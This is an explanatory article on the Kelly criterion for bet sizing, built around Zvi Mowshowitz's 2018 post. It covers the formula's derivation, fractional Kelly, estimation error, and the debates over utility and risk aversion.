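# Zvi Mowshowitz's 2018 explainer on the Kelly criterion

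## What the post says and where its formula comes from

The Kelly criterion is a formula for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet so that the money grows fastest over a long run of bets. Even on a good bet, a gambler can go broke by staking too much or gain little by staking too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, explained the formula in *The Kelly criterion*, a short post published on 15 October 2018 on his blog and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and decision-making.

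Writers on LessWrong often open with an "epistemic status", a line telling readers how to take what follows. Mowshowitz wrote "Reference Post / Introduction", so he was offering something to link to and look up, with no claim to a new idea. He wrote that people who size bets or investments without understanding Kelly do not know how to think about the problem, and that reasonable attempts to use the formula will nearly always be somewhat wrong but better than ignoring it. He told readers almost never to stake the full amount the formula gives, since that is right only under eight conditions that rarely all hold at once, and gave 25% to 50% of that amount as the sane range.

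Mowshowitz had bet on sports for a living, or close to it. In a later essay, *The Online Sports Gambling Experiment Has Failed*, he wrote that he had been "heavily involved in sports betting" and that the profits were good. He did not always follow his own advice. Four days after the Kelly post, he published a sequel, *The Art of the Overbet* (2018), in which he recalled setting aside a fixed sum for sports bets and staking far more of it than any Kelly-style formula would allow. He scaled back only after doubling the sum a few times. When he tried this again years later, he lost the whole sum.

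### Deriving the formula

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, arrived at the formula while working on a problem about communication. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information, but this rate had a clear practical meaning only where engineers could encode the messages suitably. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) gave it a meaning that needed no coding. He imagined a gambler whose private wire brings the results of games before anyone else has them, with occasional errors, while bets at the original odds are still open. Kelly proved that if those odds are fair, the fastest rate at which the gambler's money can grow equals Shannon's transmission rate for the wire.

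Gamblers got the Kelly criterion from Edward Thorp, the mathematician who worked out card counting in blackjack. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, recalled that Shannon showed him Kelly's paper at MIT in 1960. Thorp used the formula at the tables, included it in his 1962 book *Beat the Dealer*, and later ran an investment partnership on it. In 1994 he tried it on sports betting with a $50,000 bankroll and a colleague's prediction system, and was $123,000 ahead after 101 days. Much of that success came from finding good bets, which the formula does not do.

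The derivation needs only a little calculus. Suppose a bettor has a bankroll V₀, the money set aside for a series of bets, and stakes the same fraction f of whatever it holds each time. The net odds are b, meaning that each unit staked earns a profit of b on a win and vanishes on a loss. The chance of winning is p, and the chance of losing is q = 1 − p. A win then multiplies the bankroll by 1 + bf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n bets with W wins and L losses, in any order, the bankroll is

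Vₙ = V₀ (1 + bf)^W (1 − f)^L

Because this is a product, a bettor cannot simply add up the results of the separate bets. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and dividing by n gives the growth per bet:

(1/n) ln(Vₙ/V₀) = (W/n) ln(1 + bf) + (L/n) ln(1 − f)

Now the law of large numbers applies. As the bets go on, the share of wins W/n settles towards p and the share of losses L/n towards q, so the growth per bet settles towards

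g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f)

This is the growth rate, the expected change in the logarithm of the bankroll per bet. Kelly picked the logarithm because "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets". He said the choice had nothing to do with the value the gambler puts on money.

What remains is to find the f that makes g largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

pb/(1 + bf) = q/(1 − f)

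Multiplying out gives pb − pbf = q + qbf, and since p + q = 1 this reduces to bf = bp − q. Hence

f* = (bp − q)/b

The curve of g bends downwards everywhere, so this point is its only peak. The numerator, bp − q, is the edge: the expected profit on each unit staked. With no edge, the right stake is nothing. The formula can also be written as f* = p − q/b, which makes plain a fact that *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out: the stake is always smaller than the chance of winning, however generous the odds. (Readers who go from the post to Kelly's paper should watch the letters. Kelly used p for the chance of an error and q for the chance of a correct tip, the reverse of the post.)

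Kelly proved that a gambler who bets the fraction f* will, with probability one, eventually get and stay ahead of a gambler who bets any other fixed fraction. He left open how f* compares with strategies that vary the fraction from bet to bet. Thorp credits Leo Breiman with the more general proof, which covers those strategies too. Both results assume that the gambler reinvests his winnings. Kelly gives the counterexample of a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. Because his gains add up instead of compounding, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value.

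### Average and typical outcomes

The post's example is a bet with a 60% chance of winning at even odds, so p = 0.6, q = 0.4 and b = 1. The edge and f* are both 0.2, so the bettor should stake 20% of the bankroll each time. The growth rate at that stake is 0.0201, and Ben Lynn converts this to compound growth of 2.03% per bet in *The Kelly Criterion*, a tutorial on a Stanford website. The bankroll doubles about every 34 bets.

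Other stakes do worse, although anyone who looks only at averages would conclude the opposite. The table shows the bankroll after 100 bets as a multiple of the starting bankroll, first averaged over all possible outcomes and then for the median bettor, who wins 60 times.

| Stake on each bet | Average multiple | Multiple after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
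| 20% (full Kelly) | 51 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

The average final bankroll rises with the stake, right up to staking everything. Each bet adds the edge times the stake to the expected bankroll, so staking everything gives an expected multiple of 1.2 to the power 100, or about 83 million. But a bettor who does this ends with nothing unless he wins all 100 bets, a chance of about one in 15 billion trillion. The average is so high because that one outcome multiplies the bankroll by 2 to the power 100. Kelly made the same point about his own gambler, writing that the high expectation "would be little comfort" to him.

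At a 40% stake, the gap between the average and the median is less extreme but probably more dangerous, because a bettor can lose money without anything dramatic happening. The average result is 2,200 times the starting money, while the median bettor loses 22% of it. The bettor needs at least 61 wins in 100 to finish ahead, which is slightly less likely than not. Even a bettor who stakes 20% needs at least 56 wins, and is behind after 100 bets about 18% of the time.

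One win and one loss at stake f multiply the bankroll by (1 + f)(1 − f), which is 1 − f². At a 20% stake that is 0.96, a loss of 4%. At 40% it is 0.84, a loss of 16%. A bettor with 60 wins and 40 losses has 40 such pairs and 20 extra wins. At 20%, the pairs shrink the bankroll to about a fifth and the extra wins multiply it by 38, so the bettor ends with 7.5 times the starting bankroll. At 40%, the extra wins multiply it by 837, but the pairs shrink it to less than a thousandth, so the bettor ends with less than they started with.

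Thorp gives the general version. For small stakes the growth rate is close to

g(f) ≈ mf − s²f²/2

where m is the edge and s² is the variance of the result per unit staked. The first term is the gain from the edge and the second is the cost of the swings. Doubling the stake doubles the gain and quadruples the cost, so past some point a larger stake slows growth, and past a further point it reverses it. Staking more than f* is overbetting.

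People do not seem to work this out unaided. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) offered 61 finance students and young professionals the same bet as the post's example, with real money. Each player got $25 and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, and was told that it came up heads 60% of the time. Over the 300 flips that fit into the time, a player staking 20% of their balance on each flip would have an expected balance of about $3.2 million and a median one of $10,504, so the experimenters capped the payout at $250. In their simulations, 95% of players who staked any constant fraction from 10% to 20% reached the cap. Only 21% of the real players did, even counting anyone who got to $200. Another 28% went bust, and 18 players bet everything on a single flip at some point.

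The average stake in the experiment was 15% of the bankroll, which is a reasonable size. Players lost by swinging between tiny and huge bets, by doubling up after losses, and in many cases by betting on tails. This supports Mowshowitz's claim fairly well that a rough use of Kelly beats ignoring it. Even a constant 5%, a quarter of the full Kelly stake, reached the cap about 70% of the time in simulation. A constant 40% did too, but that result makes overbetting look better than it is, because the simulated player stopped on reaching the cap and needed only one lucky run to get there. Players who had heard of Kelly didn't necessarily use it. Of the five who had, one barely doubled the $25 and another only broke even.

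### The post's two rules of thumb

Mowshowitz gave readers a shortcut for the arithmetic, which is to size the bet so that a win adds a percentage of the bankroll equal to the percentage edge. In the coin example the edge is 20%, so the bettor tries to win 20%, which at even odds means staking 20%. The shortcut's value is clearer at other odds, where the stake and the possible win differ. A bet that pays 2 to 1 and wins 40% of the time also has an edge of 20% (2 × 0.4 − 0.6). The bettor should still try to win 20% of the bankroll, but at 2 to 1 that takes a stake of only 10%, the same stake the full formula gives.

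The shortcut is exact at any odds because it rearranges the formula: a winning bet pays b times the stake, and b × f* = bp − q, which is the edge. Lynn writes the formula as edge divided by odds and applies it to a loaded die that shows a six 20% of the time, with a bet on six paying 5 to 1. The edge is again 20%, and the right stake is 4% of the bankroll. All three bets have the same expected profit per unit staked, but the right stakes are 20%, 10% and 4%. A bettor who always staked the edge would bet five times too much on the die.

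The post's other rule is about overbetting. At twice the Kelly amount, Mowshowitz wrote, the bankroll will on average not grow at all in geometric terms, and at anything beyond that it will shrink. This one is an approximation. It follows from Thorp's formula for small stakes, which peaks at f = m/s². If a bettor stakes c times that peak amount, the growth rate becomes

g ≈ (m²/2s²) × c(2 − c)

The first factor is the best growth available, and c(2 − c) is the share of it that the bettor gets. Betting half Kelly gives the bettor 0.5 × 1.5, or 75%, of that growth. Betting one and a half times Kelly gives the same share, but with swings three times as large as at half Kelly. At c = 2, the share is zero.

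For the 60% coin the curve is close but not perfect. By the exact formula, half Kelly gets 74.7% of the best growth, one and a half times Kelly gets 73%, and twice Kelly loses money slowly, which is why the table has 0.78 in the 40% row and not 1. The true break-even stake is 38.9%. With a smaller edge the match is better. Thorp's example is a coin that wins 53% of the time, for which full Kelly is 6% and the break-even stake is 11.97%, as near to double as anyone could care about. (That coin also shows how much a thin edge costs. The best growth varies roughly with the square of the edge, so this bettor needs about 385 bets to double the bankroll, against 34 for the 60% coin.)

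At the exact break-even stake, a bankroll that is "not growing" still swings without limit, rising above any given level and falling towards zero over and over. Thorp makes this point in correcting an author who wrote, roughly, that it would stay near its starting value.

With a large edge, the rule puts the break-even stake too high. At even odds and a 75% chance of winning, full Kelly is 50%, so twice Kelly means staking everything, and the first loss wipes out the bankroll. The true break-even stake is about 84%, or 1.7 times Kelly. At long odds, the rule puts the break-even stake too low. On Lynn's loaded die, twice Kelly is 8%, and the bankroll still grows at about 15% of the best rate. The true break-even stake is about 8.4%.

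The long-odds error only makes a bettor slightly too cautious, but the error at large edges could ruin someone. A bettor with the 75% coin who stakes 95% of the bankroll is betting 1.9 times the Kelly amount. For that bet, c(2 − c) gives a growth rate of 19% of the best rate, but the exact formula shows the typical bankroll shrinking by 22% with every bet.

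## Why the post advises betting less than the formula says

Mowshowitz listed eight conditions for betting full Kelly and thought at least seven of them almost never hold. Most of the failures he describes are reasons to bet more rather than less. He did not sort them by direction, so the last column of this table shows whether each is a reason to bet more or less.

| Full Kelly is right if | What Mowshowitz says usually happens | Effect on the stake |
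|---|---|---|
| The bettor cares only about long-run growth | Extra money loses its value more slowly than that goal implies | Larger |
| Losing the whole bankroll would be infinitely bad | The game ends, but the bettor lives | Larger |
| There are no fixed costs | Costs, including time, make a tiny bankroll hardly worth betting with | Larger when the bankroll is small |
| Bets have no minimum or maximum size | Big bettors run into limits and worse odds, while small ones find easier bets | Mixed |
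| Chances to bet with an edge never run out | They do run out | Larger, if it changes at all |
| Money enters and leaves the bankroll only through bets | The bettor can usually earn money elsewhere and add it | Larger |
| The bettor can handle the swings | The bettor can't | Smaller |
| The bettor knows the edge exactly | The bettor doesn't | Smaller |

Size limits have mixed effects because a minimum bet makes it possible to go completely broke, while a ceiling makes further winnings less useful. Haghani and Dewey thought a player in their coin game who suspected a cap on the payout should start by betting 10% or 15% instead of the full 20%, then bet even less after discovering the cap.

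So 25% to 50% of Kelly is the sane range only if the last two conditions outweigh most of the others. It helps that Mowshowitz gave this range only for a bankroll that the bettor cannot replenish, from a salary for example. Elsewhere in the post, he wrote that someone betting for profit whose bankroll has dwindled to almost nothing should bet it all and walk away if the bet loses, since one cent needs seven doublings to become a dollar. Someone betting to collect data and experience should keep bets tiny instead. He called not knowing one's edge the most important reason for betting less.

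### Handling the swings

Fractional Kelly means staking a fixed share of the full Kelly amount, which reduces drawdowns much more than it reduces growth. Thorp approximates the risk of a drawdown by treating the logarithm of the bankroll, over many small bets, as a random walk with an upward drift of g per bet and a variance of v per bet. The chance that the bankroll ever falls to a fraction x of its starting value is then about x^(2g/v).

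Let G be the growth rate at full Kelly. Staking c times the Kelly amount gives growth of about G × c(2 − c), as before, with a variance of about 2G × c². Dividing one by the other removes G, which leaves

chance of ever falling to x ≈ x^(2/c − 1)

The exponent is 1 at full Kelly, 3 at half and 7 at a quarter.

| Stake | Share of best growth | Chance of ever losing half | Chance of ever losing 90% | Chance of doubling before halving |
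|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 100% | 50% | 10% | 67% |
| Half Kelly | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 89% |
| Quarter Kelly | 44% | 0.8% | 1 in 10 million | 99% |

Since G drops out, finding better bets doesn't make deep falls any rarer for someone who stays at full Kelly; it only gets the bettor through them faster. The approximation is rougher for large bets. With the 60% coin, the true chance of the bankroll ever halving at full Kelly is between 40% and 50%, because a bettor losing 20% at a time tends to jump past the halfway mark. SimonM (2021), in *Never Go Full Kelly*, a LessWrong post that builds on the last two of Mowshowitz's conditions, points out that three losses in a row cut the bankroll roughly in half, and that this happens about once every 24 flips.

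The swings also last a long time. Thorp calculated that an investor whose money grows at 10% a year under full Kelly must wait 80 years for a 98% chance of being ahead. Half Kelly lowers the growth rate to 7.5% but shortens the wait to about 36 years. (Thorp gives 26.7 years because he left the growth rate at 10%.) In Thorp's experience, most people strongly preferred half Kelly or something near it.

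In *Optimal Betting*, Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025) multiply the variance of log growth by a weight for how much the bettor dislikes swings, subtract the result from the growth rate, and maximise what is left. Any weight above zero leads to a stake below full Kelly. For an even-odds coin that wins 75% of the time, a weight of one lowers the stake from 50% of the bankroll to about 20%, or 40% of Kelly. This reduces growth by 38% and variance by 86%, which most people would probably accept. But the weight is a matter of taste, and every fraction of Kelly is right for some weight, so dislike of swings can justify betting less without justifying 25% to 50% of Kelly in particular.

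The coin game comes close to testing how badly people handle swings when they know the edge, since three quarters of the players who later answered Haghani and Dewey's question about the stated odds had believed them. A third of the players still finished with less than their original $25. The average payout was $91, against an expected payout of nearly $240 for steady betting. Two thirds of the players bet on tails at some point, and those who did so most often tended to do it just after a run of heads. The players' betting did not improve as the game went on. Those who put everything on one flip raised their chance of ruin from almost nothing to 40%, or 60% if they chose tails.

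This is only indirect evidence about whether people keep their nerve, since the experimenters supplied the money and few players had a method to abandon. Someone with a good rule and half their savings at stake faces a different and probably harder test.

### Betting on a mistaken edge

Suppose a bettor believes they have a 60% chance of winning a coin-flip bet at even odds, and stakes either 20% of their bankroll (full Kelly) or 10% (half Kelly). The bankroll's growth rate per bet depends on the true chance of winning.

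| True chance | Growth at a 20% stake | Growth at a 10% stake | Best possible growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | −0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 60% | 0.0201 | 0.0150 | 0.0201 |
| 65% | 0.0404 | 0.0251 | 0.0457 |

If the true chance of winning is 55%, the 20% stake is twice the Kelly stake and produces no growth, while the 10% stake is the best possible.

Half Kelly does worse in the bottom row. If the true probability is 65%, it gives up about 0.021 of growth per bet, four times what full Kelly gives up in the top row. Mowshowitz's answer to this was "You're gonna be rich anyway", and he has a point, since a half Kelly bettor with a 65% coin still doubles the bankroll every 28 bets, while a full Kelly bettor with a 55% coin sees no growth. How much weight this deserves depends on whether bettors more often overestimate or underestimate their edge.

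Thorp expected bettors to overestimate their edge more often than they underestimate it. A betting system may owe its good record to chance patterns in old data. Systems that do work attract money, which reduces the edge. Even in blackjack, where the odds can be calculated precisely, players get tired and make errors. Thorp recommended betting anything from half Kelly to just under full Kelly, a higher range than Mowshowitz's.

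A bettor can spot a good bet and still lose money by overestimating it. Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*, describe a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The bookmaker thinks the figure is 65%, takes a 5% margin, and offers about 1.71 to 1 on tails. The bettor thinks heads has a 55% chance and correctly bets on tails. Both are five points off, but the bettor estimates an edge of 22% when the real edge is under 9%. Full Kelly on the bettor's estimate is 13% of the bankroll, about 2.6 times the right amount, and at that stake the bankroll shrinks. Half Kelly on the same bad estimate gets 92% of the best possible growth, and quarter Kelly gets 88%. This example is especially favorable to Mowshowitz's range.

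Uhrín and colleagues tested betting strategies on real odds from horse racing, basketball and football. They found that bettors needed some form of risk control in practice, and that an adaptive version of fractional Kelly suited a wide range of settings.

### How much to shrink the stake

Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, asked how much to bet when the estimated chance of winning is noisy. They held the true chance fixed, let the estimate vary randomly around it, and looked for the multiple of the Kelly stake with the best average growth. This multiple was always below one, provided the bettor could take either side of the bet. In simulations and on tennis betting data, they found that the smaller stakes did better than the unadjusted Kelly stakes.

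A short calculation for small edges at even odds shows why. Let the true edge be a, and let the estimated edge be a + e, where the error e averages zero and has standard deviation σ. The bettor stakes k(a + e), and the growth rate is about a times the stake minus half the stake squared. Averaged over the errors, this is

average growth ≈ ka² − k²(a² + σ²)/2

The noise leaves the average stake alone, so the gain from the edge doesn't change. But it raises the average squared stake, and with it the cost of the swings. The best multiple is

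k = a²/(a² + σ²)

If S = a/σ, this becomes 1 − 1/(1 + S²), the rule of thumb in *Never Go Full Kelly*. For a coin that wins 70% of the time, an error of 20 percentage points in the estimated chance makes S equal to 1, so the bettor should stake half Kelly. With an error of 5 points, the bettor should stake 94% of Kelly. Morse gets much the same results from the exact model in *Fractional Kelly*, a set of notes on Baker and McHale's paper.

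The formula requires the true edge, which a bettor who needs the formula doesn't know. Someone who believes the probability is 60%, give or take 5 points, would calculate S as 2 and stake 80% of Kelly. If the true probability is 55%, S is really 1 and the right stake was 50% of Kelly on average. Overestimating the edge therefore also makes the correction too small. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, studied a similar model in which the bettor trusts the estimate. In preliminary work, they found it difficult to improve on this by allowing for error. The size of the correction also depends on how one scores mistakes. *Modified Kelly Criteria* derives several corrected stakes for sports bets, which are all below full Kelly in the cases studied but differ markedly.

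### Averaging with the market

A bettor also has the odds to learn from. Odds of b to 1 imply a probability of 1/(1 + b), ignoring the bookmaker's margin. Call this m, the market's probability (not the edge, as in Thorp's formula earlier). Then b = (1 − m)/m, and putting this into f* = p − q/b gives

f* = (p − m)/(1 − m)

Now suppose the bettor suspects that the market knows something, and moves to a weighted average of the two probabilities, kp + (1 − k)m. The gap between this average and m is k(p − m), so the Kelly stake becomes

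k(p − m)/(1 − m) = kf*

Averaging your probability estimate with the market's is equivalent to betting a fraction of Kelly. SimonM uses this to interpret each fraction as a claim about how much the bettor knows relative to the market. A half Kelly bettor claims to know as much as the market, though not the same things. A third of Kelly suits someone whose private information is about half as important as the market's. By the same arithmetic, Mowshowitz's range of 25% to 50% means giving the market between one and three times as much weight as oneself. That seems reasonable for most people, though it seems to give some of them too much weight.

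Mowshowitz has done this kind of averaging himself. In a review of betting on the 2020 US presidential election, which SimonM quotes, he considered a future race in which the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave one side a 90% chance and the market gave it 62%. His own estimate would be about 80%. That puts 64% of the weight on the model and lowers the Kelly stake from 74% of the bankroll to 47%. Halving that stake because of the swings would bring it to 24%, about a third of the original Kelly stake and back inside his range. His weighting varied with the situation. If the model gave one side 62% and the market gave the other side 62%, he would weight them equally and call the race even. He would also trust the market more when the election was still far off.

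### Demski's objection

In a comment on *Never Go Full Kelly*, Abram Demski, a researcher who writes about decision theory, wrote that a bettor who averages their estimate with the market's is still betting full Kelly, only on a better estimate. He accepted that adjustment but rejected the separate claim that uncertainty about a probability is a reason to bet less. He argued that a final estimate of 60% already accounts for the possibility that the true frequency is higher or lower, so a bettor who wants to maximise expected log wealth should stake full Kelly on it.

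The mathematics supports him. For a given stake, the growth rate is a straight-line function of p, so only the average value of p matters. If the estimate is 60% and the truth is equally likely to be 55% or 65%, averaging the top and bottom rows of the earlier table gives a growth rate of 0.0201 for full Kelly and 0.0150 for half Kelly. No other stake gives a higher growth rate than full Kelly.

SimonM replied that an estimate that is too high reduces growth more than one that is too low. This is true, but the difference is tiny for a small edge. If the true probability of winning is 55%, a bettor who estimates 50% doesn't bet and gives up 0.0050 of growth, while one who estimates 60% gives up 0.0051. The real disagreement is over whether to fix the true probability and let the estimate vary, as Baker and McHale do, or to fix the estimate and let the true probability vary, as Demski does.

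Suppose that every coin wins 55% of the time, and that the bettor estimates 50% half the time and 60% the other half. Full Kelly then earns nothing on either estimate, while half Kelly earns 0.0050 on the coins estimated at 60%. But a bettor who kept records would notice that those coins win only 55% of the time and would correct the estimate to 55%. Full Kelly would then stake 10%, the same as half Kelly on the raw estimate. So Baker and McHale are right when the bettor uses raw estimates, but Demski is right once the bettor has corrected them.

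Aldous and Bruss distinguish in general between unbiased estimates, which average out to the truth, and calibrated ones, for which events that the bettor rates at 60% happen about 60% of the time. Neither property implies the other, although they nearly coincide when errors are small. Hakobyan and Lototsky cite research with a similar result for portfolios, in which investors who pull their estimates of returns towards a safe rate and then bet full Kelly end up with fractional Kelly portfolios.

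A good track record isn't enough to justify betting. SimonM gave the example of a sports forecaster who always says 50% and is perfectly calibrated, but shouldn't be betting. Demski answered that the problem is an opponent who knows more, which is a reason to average your estimate with the market's. That seems right, and it means that bettors have to be calibrated on the bets they actually take. If the market correctly prices a team at 30%, the forecaster sees a 20-point edge where there is none. Large disagreements with the market look like the best bets, but they are also where the bettor is most likely to be wrong.

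Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, regard fractional Kelly as a way to moderate short-term risk, and call the growth lost to bad estimates "still an open issue". They model a stock that moves up or down by a set factor each round, and let the investor also buy or sell put options, which pay out if the stock falls far enough. The options add nothing to growth if the investor's estimates are correct. But if the investor misjudges the size of the moves, the Kelly portfolios with and without options err in different ways, and a suitable mixture of the two still performs well in the long run. The proof covers only this simple market, and a sports bettor usually has no comparable second bet to mix in.

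## Whether the rule depends on valuing money logarithmically

Even someone who knows the edge exactly may have good reason not to stake the Kelly amount, because people want different things from money. Economists turned this into an objection to the formula itself. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent in a few specific ways acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Kelly betting maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so these economists concluded that it is right only for people with logarithmic utility, who value every doubling of their wealth equally.

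The second premise is true whatever Kelly's reasons were for choosing the logarithm. People can dispute the first, but Joe Zimmerman, in the LessWrong post *Why Bet Kelly?*, thought that rejecting it would be "quite drastic", since the consistency conditions are so weak. The word "only" is still open to question, because a long series of bets may lead people with many different utility functions to bet in roughly the same way.

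### Samuelson's objection and Ziemba's reply

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that the Kelly criterion isn't the best rule for people who don't value money logarithmically. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, first published in 1971, Samuelson (2011) accepted that over a long enough series a Kelly bettor is "virtually certain" to end up richer than someone who bets differently. But he denied that this makes Kelly the best strategy for any finite number of bets, or even close to the best. His counterexample was a person whose utility is a power of wealth, such as its square root, who should prefer a different stake however long the series.

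In 1979 Samuelson made the case again in words of one syllable, in a paper whose title begins *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*. He wrote that the Kelly bettor "will, with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". But Samuelson would have bet to suit his own taste for risk and saw no reason to adopt someone else's.

William Ziemba, a finance professor who favoured Kelly betting, had exchanged letters with Samuelson about it. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, published after Samuelson's death, Ziemba (2016) conceded most of the theory. He agreed that Kelly betting maximises expected utility only for logarithmic utility, and said that its supporters had never claimed otherwise. He also agreed that no series of bets is long enough to guarantee a good result, and illustrated this with 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets. Each run started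 with 1,000 units of money, and every bet had a 14% edge, with odds from 1 to 1 up to 5 to 1.

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final bankroll | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Worst final bankroll | 18 | 145 |
| Runs that ended ahead | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that ended above 100 times the start | 166 | 1 |

The worst full Kelly run lost 98% of the money on 700 favorable bets, but Samuelson's objection would stand even if the Kelly bettor came out ahead every time in practice. Someone else might still prefer a small chance of a much larger fortune, or a safer path to a smaller one.

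Ziemba argued that Kelly betting is still valuable in many applications. He quoted the economist Harry Markowitz, who thought it fair to say that one portfolio does better than another "in the long run" if it eventually pulls ahead and stays there, but granted that an investor with a finite life needn't choose it. Ziemba and Samuelson also came close to agreeing on practice. Samuelson suggested in his letters that half Kelly, the top of the range Mowshowitz considers sane, describes investors better than full Kelly does, and Ziemba agreed that half Kelly adds a lot of security for the growth it gives up.

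### How the stake changes with risk aversion

Economists measure attitudes to risk with a number γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When wealth doubles, the value of one more dollar is divided by 2^γ. It falls by 29% at γ = 0.5 (square-root utility), 50% at γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), and 75% at γ = 2.

Whelan (2023), in *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?*, gives the best stake for any γ. In the notation used here, the derivation starts from the condition that a slightly larger stake should add as much expected utility through wins as it takes away through losses:

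pb/(1 + bf)^γ = q/(1 − f)^γ

Solving for f gives

f = (R − 1)/(R + b), where R = (pb/q)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1 this reduces to the Kelly formula. For the 60% coin at even odds, R is 1.5^(1/γ), and the results vary widely with γ. The last two columns show the bankroll after 100 bets as a multiple of the starting bankroll.

| γ | Best stake | Median multiple | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 1.1 | 1,650 |
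| 1 (logarithmic) | 20% | 7.5 | 51 |
| 2 | 10% | 4.5 | 7.4 |

The top row gives numbers for Samuelson's counterexample. A bettor who stakes 38% will probably gain little from 100 favourable bets, because the typical bankroll stops growing at a stake of 38.9%. A bettor with square-root utility should still choose 38% over full Kelly, because by that measure it is as good as a guaranteed 50-fold gain, while full Kelly is only as good as a guaranteed 20-fold gain.

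People often divide the Kelly stake by γ as a shortcut. This works well for this coin, but Whelan found large errors in other cases. With a 75% chance of winning at even odds, full Kelly is 50%, so the shortcut would have a bettor with γ = 0.5 stake everything, when the correct stake is 80%.

Mowshowitz's first two conditions for full Kelly can be stated using γ. He thought the value of extra money falls "far less than geometrically", which amounts to saying γ is below 1. Losing everything is infinitely bad under logarithmic utility, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as wealth goes to zero, but the loss is finite at any γ below 1. A commenter asked if both points were actually reasons to take more risk than Kelly. Mowshowitz agreed that some of his conditions were, "at which point you consider throwing the rules out the window".

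He gave no evidence that γ is below 1, and other writers' views suggest that it is higher. Haghani and Dewey thought that logarithmic utility implies more tolerance for risk than most people show, which would put γ above 1 and the stake below full Kelly. Another commenter argued that someone who spends money only on themselves eventually gains nothing from having more. But how people bet is weak evidence of what money is worth to them, because many treat a small bankroll as if it were everything they own.

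### Linear utility inside a long game

At γ = 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to a bettor however rich they already are. The commenter who had raised the first two conditions suggested that such a person should bet everything every time. Mowshowitz disagreed because money in the bankroll is also a means of making more money, unless bet sizes are unlimited or no good bets remain. He concluded that someone can value money linearly outside the game without valuing it linearly inside the game.

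Someone else took this further and argued that a long enough game makes the value of money logarithmic, because compounding is the only way to get rich from a small edge. A third commenter showed that this is wrong when bets have no upper limit. Suppose the bettor reaches the last round with x dollars and stakes a fraction f at even odds. The expected final amount is

x(1 + (2p − 1)f)

If the bettor has any edge, this is largest at f = 1, where it equals 2px. So x dollars before the last round are worth 2px, which is still linear in x. The bettor therefore faces the same kind of choice one round earlier and again stakes everything. This reasoning applies to every earlier round, however many there are.

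Baker came to the same conclusion in *When and why should you use the Kelly criterion?*, a LessWrong dialogue. He worked through finite games by the same method to try to prove his partner wrong, but changed his mind. The two decided that a Kelly bettor needs either a utility function with a limit or some further goal, such as not going broke or getting richer than other people.

The proof refutes the claim that repetition alone makes Kelly right for everyone. It doesn't refute Mowshowitz's weaker claim, because he had made an exception for bets of unlimited size.

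### How a cap restores caution

Now suppose the same bettor, still with a 60% coin, values every dollar up to $250 equally and dollars beyond that at nothing, as in Haghani and Dewey's experiment. With one bet left and no more than $125, the best move is to stake everything, so each extra dollar in hand adds $1.20 to the expected payout. Someone with more than $125 needs to stake only enough to reach $250, and an extra dollar adds 80 cents. With two bets left, an extra dollar is worth $1.44 to someone with less than $62.50, 96 cents from there up to $187.50, and 64 cents above that. Because extra dollars add less as the bettor's wealth grows, the bettor is now somewhat averse to risk, despite valuing every dollar up to the cap equally.

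Zimmerman did this calculation over many rounds. The final goal was the number of lives saved, which rose linearly with money up to a point and then stayed flat. With a modest edge and a long series of bets ahead, the value of money at the start looked surprisingly like a logarithm and dropped steeply near zero. It can't be a logarithm, because it has a floor and a ceiling. Zimmerman therefore regarded the Kelly bet as an approximation, and noted that the best bet could be well above or below it.

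*The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, solves the experimenters' game exactly and finds departures in both directions. If V(w, n) is the value of having w dollars with n bets left, then

V(w, n) = max over x of [0.6 V(min(w + x, 250), n − 1) + 0.4 V(w − x, n − 1)]

where x is the stake and V(w, 0) = w. Starting with $25, full Kelly is $5. With three bets or fewer, the best first bet is the whole $25. It is $14 with ten bets, $6 with 50 and only $3 with 150, since a player with plenty of time has little reason to hurry towards the cap. Over the full 300 bets, perfect play earns $246.61 on average, against about $240 for a modified Kelly strategy. The gap is largest in a game of 23 bets, at about $36.

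Commenters on Mowshowitz's post discussed a smaller example. Two players start with $10 each, and one of them may bet up to 100 times on a coin that wins 60% of the time, stopping if either player goes broke. Betting the whole $10 at once loses 40% of the time, while betting a dollar at a time almost always wins. Full Kelly would open with $2. One commenter calculated the best play and found an expected final balance of about $19.56, against $18.87 for Kelly. The best opening bet came out at 64, 58 or 21 cents depending on the precision of the arithmetic, because the choice hardly affected the result, but it was always far below $2. Another commenter pointed out that without the 100-bet limit, betting any fixed fraction below 38.9% eventually wins, so Kelly is one of many fractions that work.

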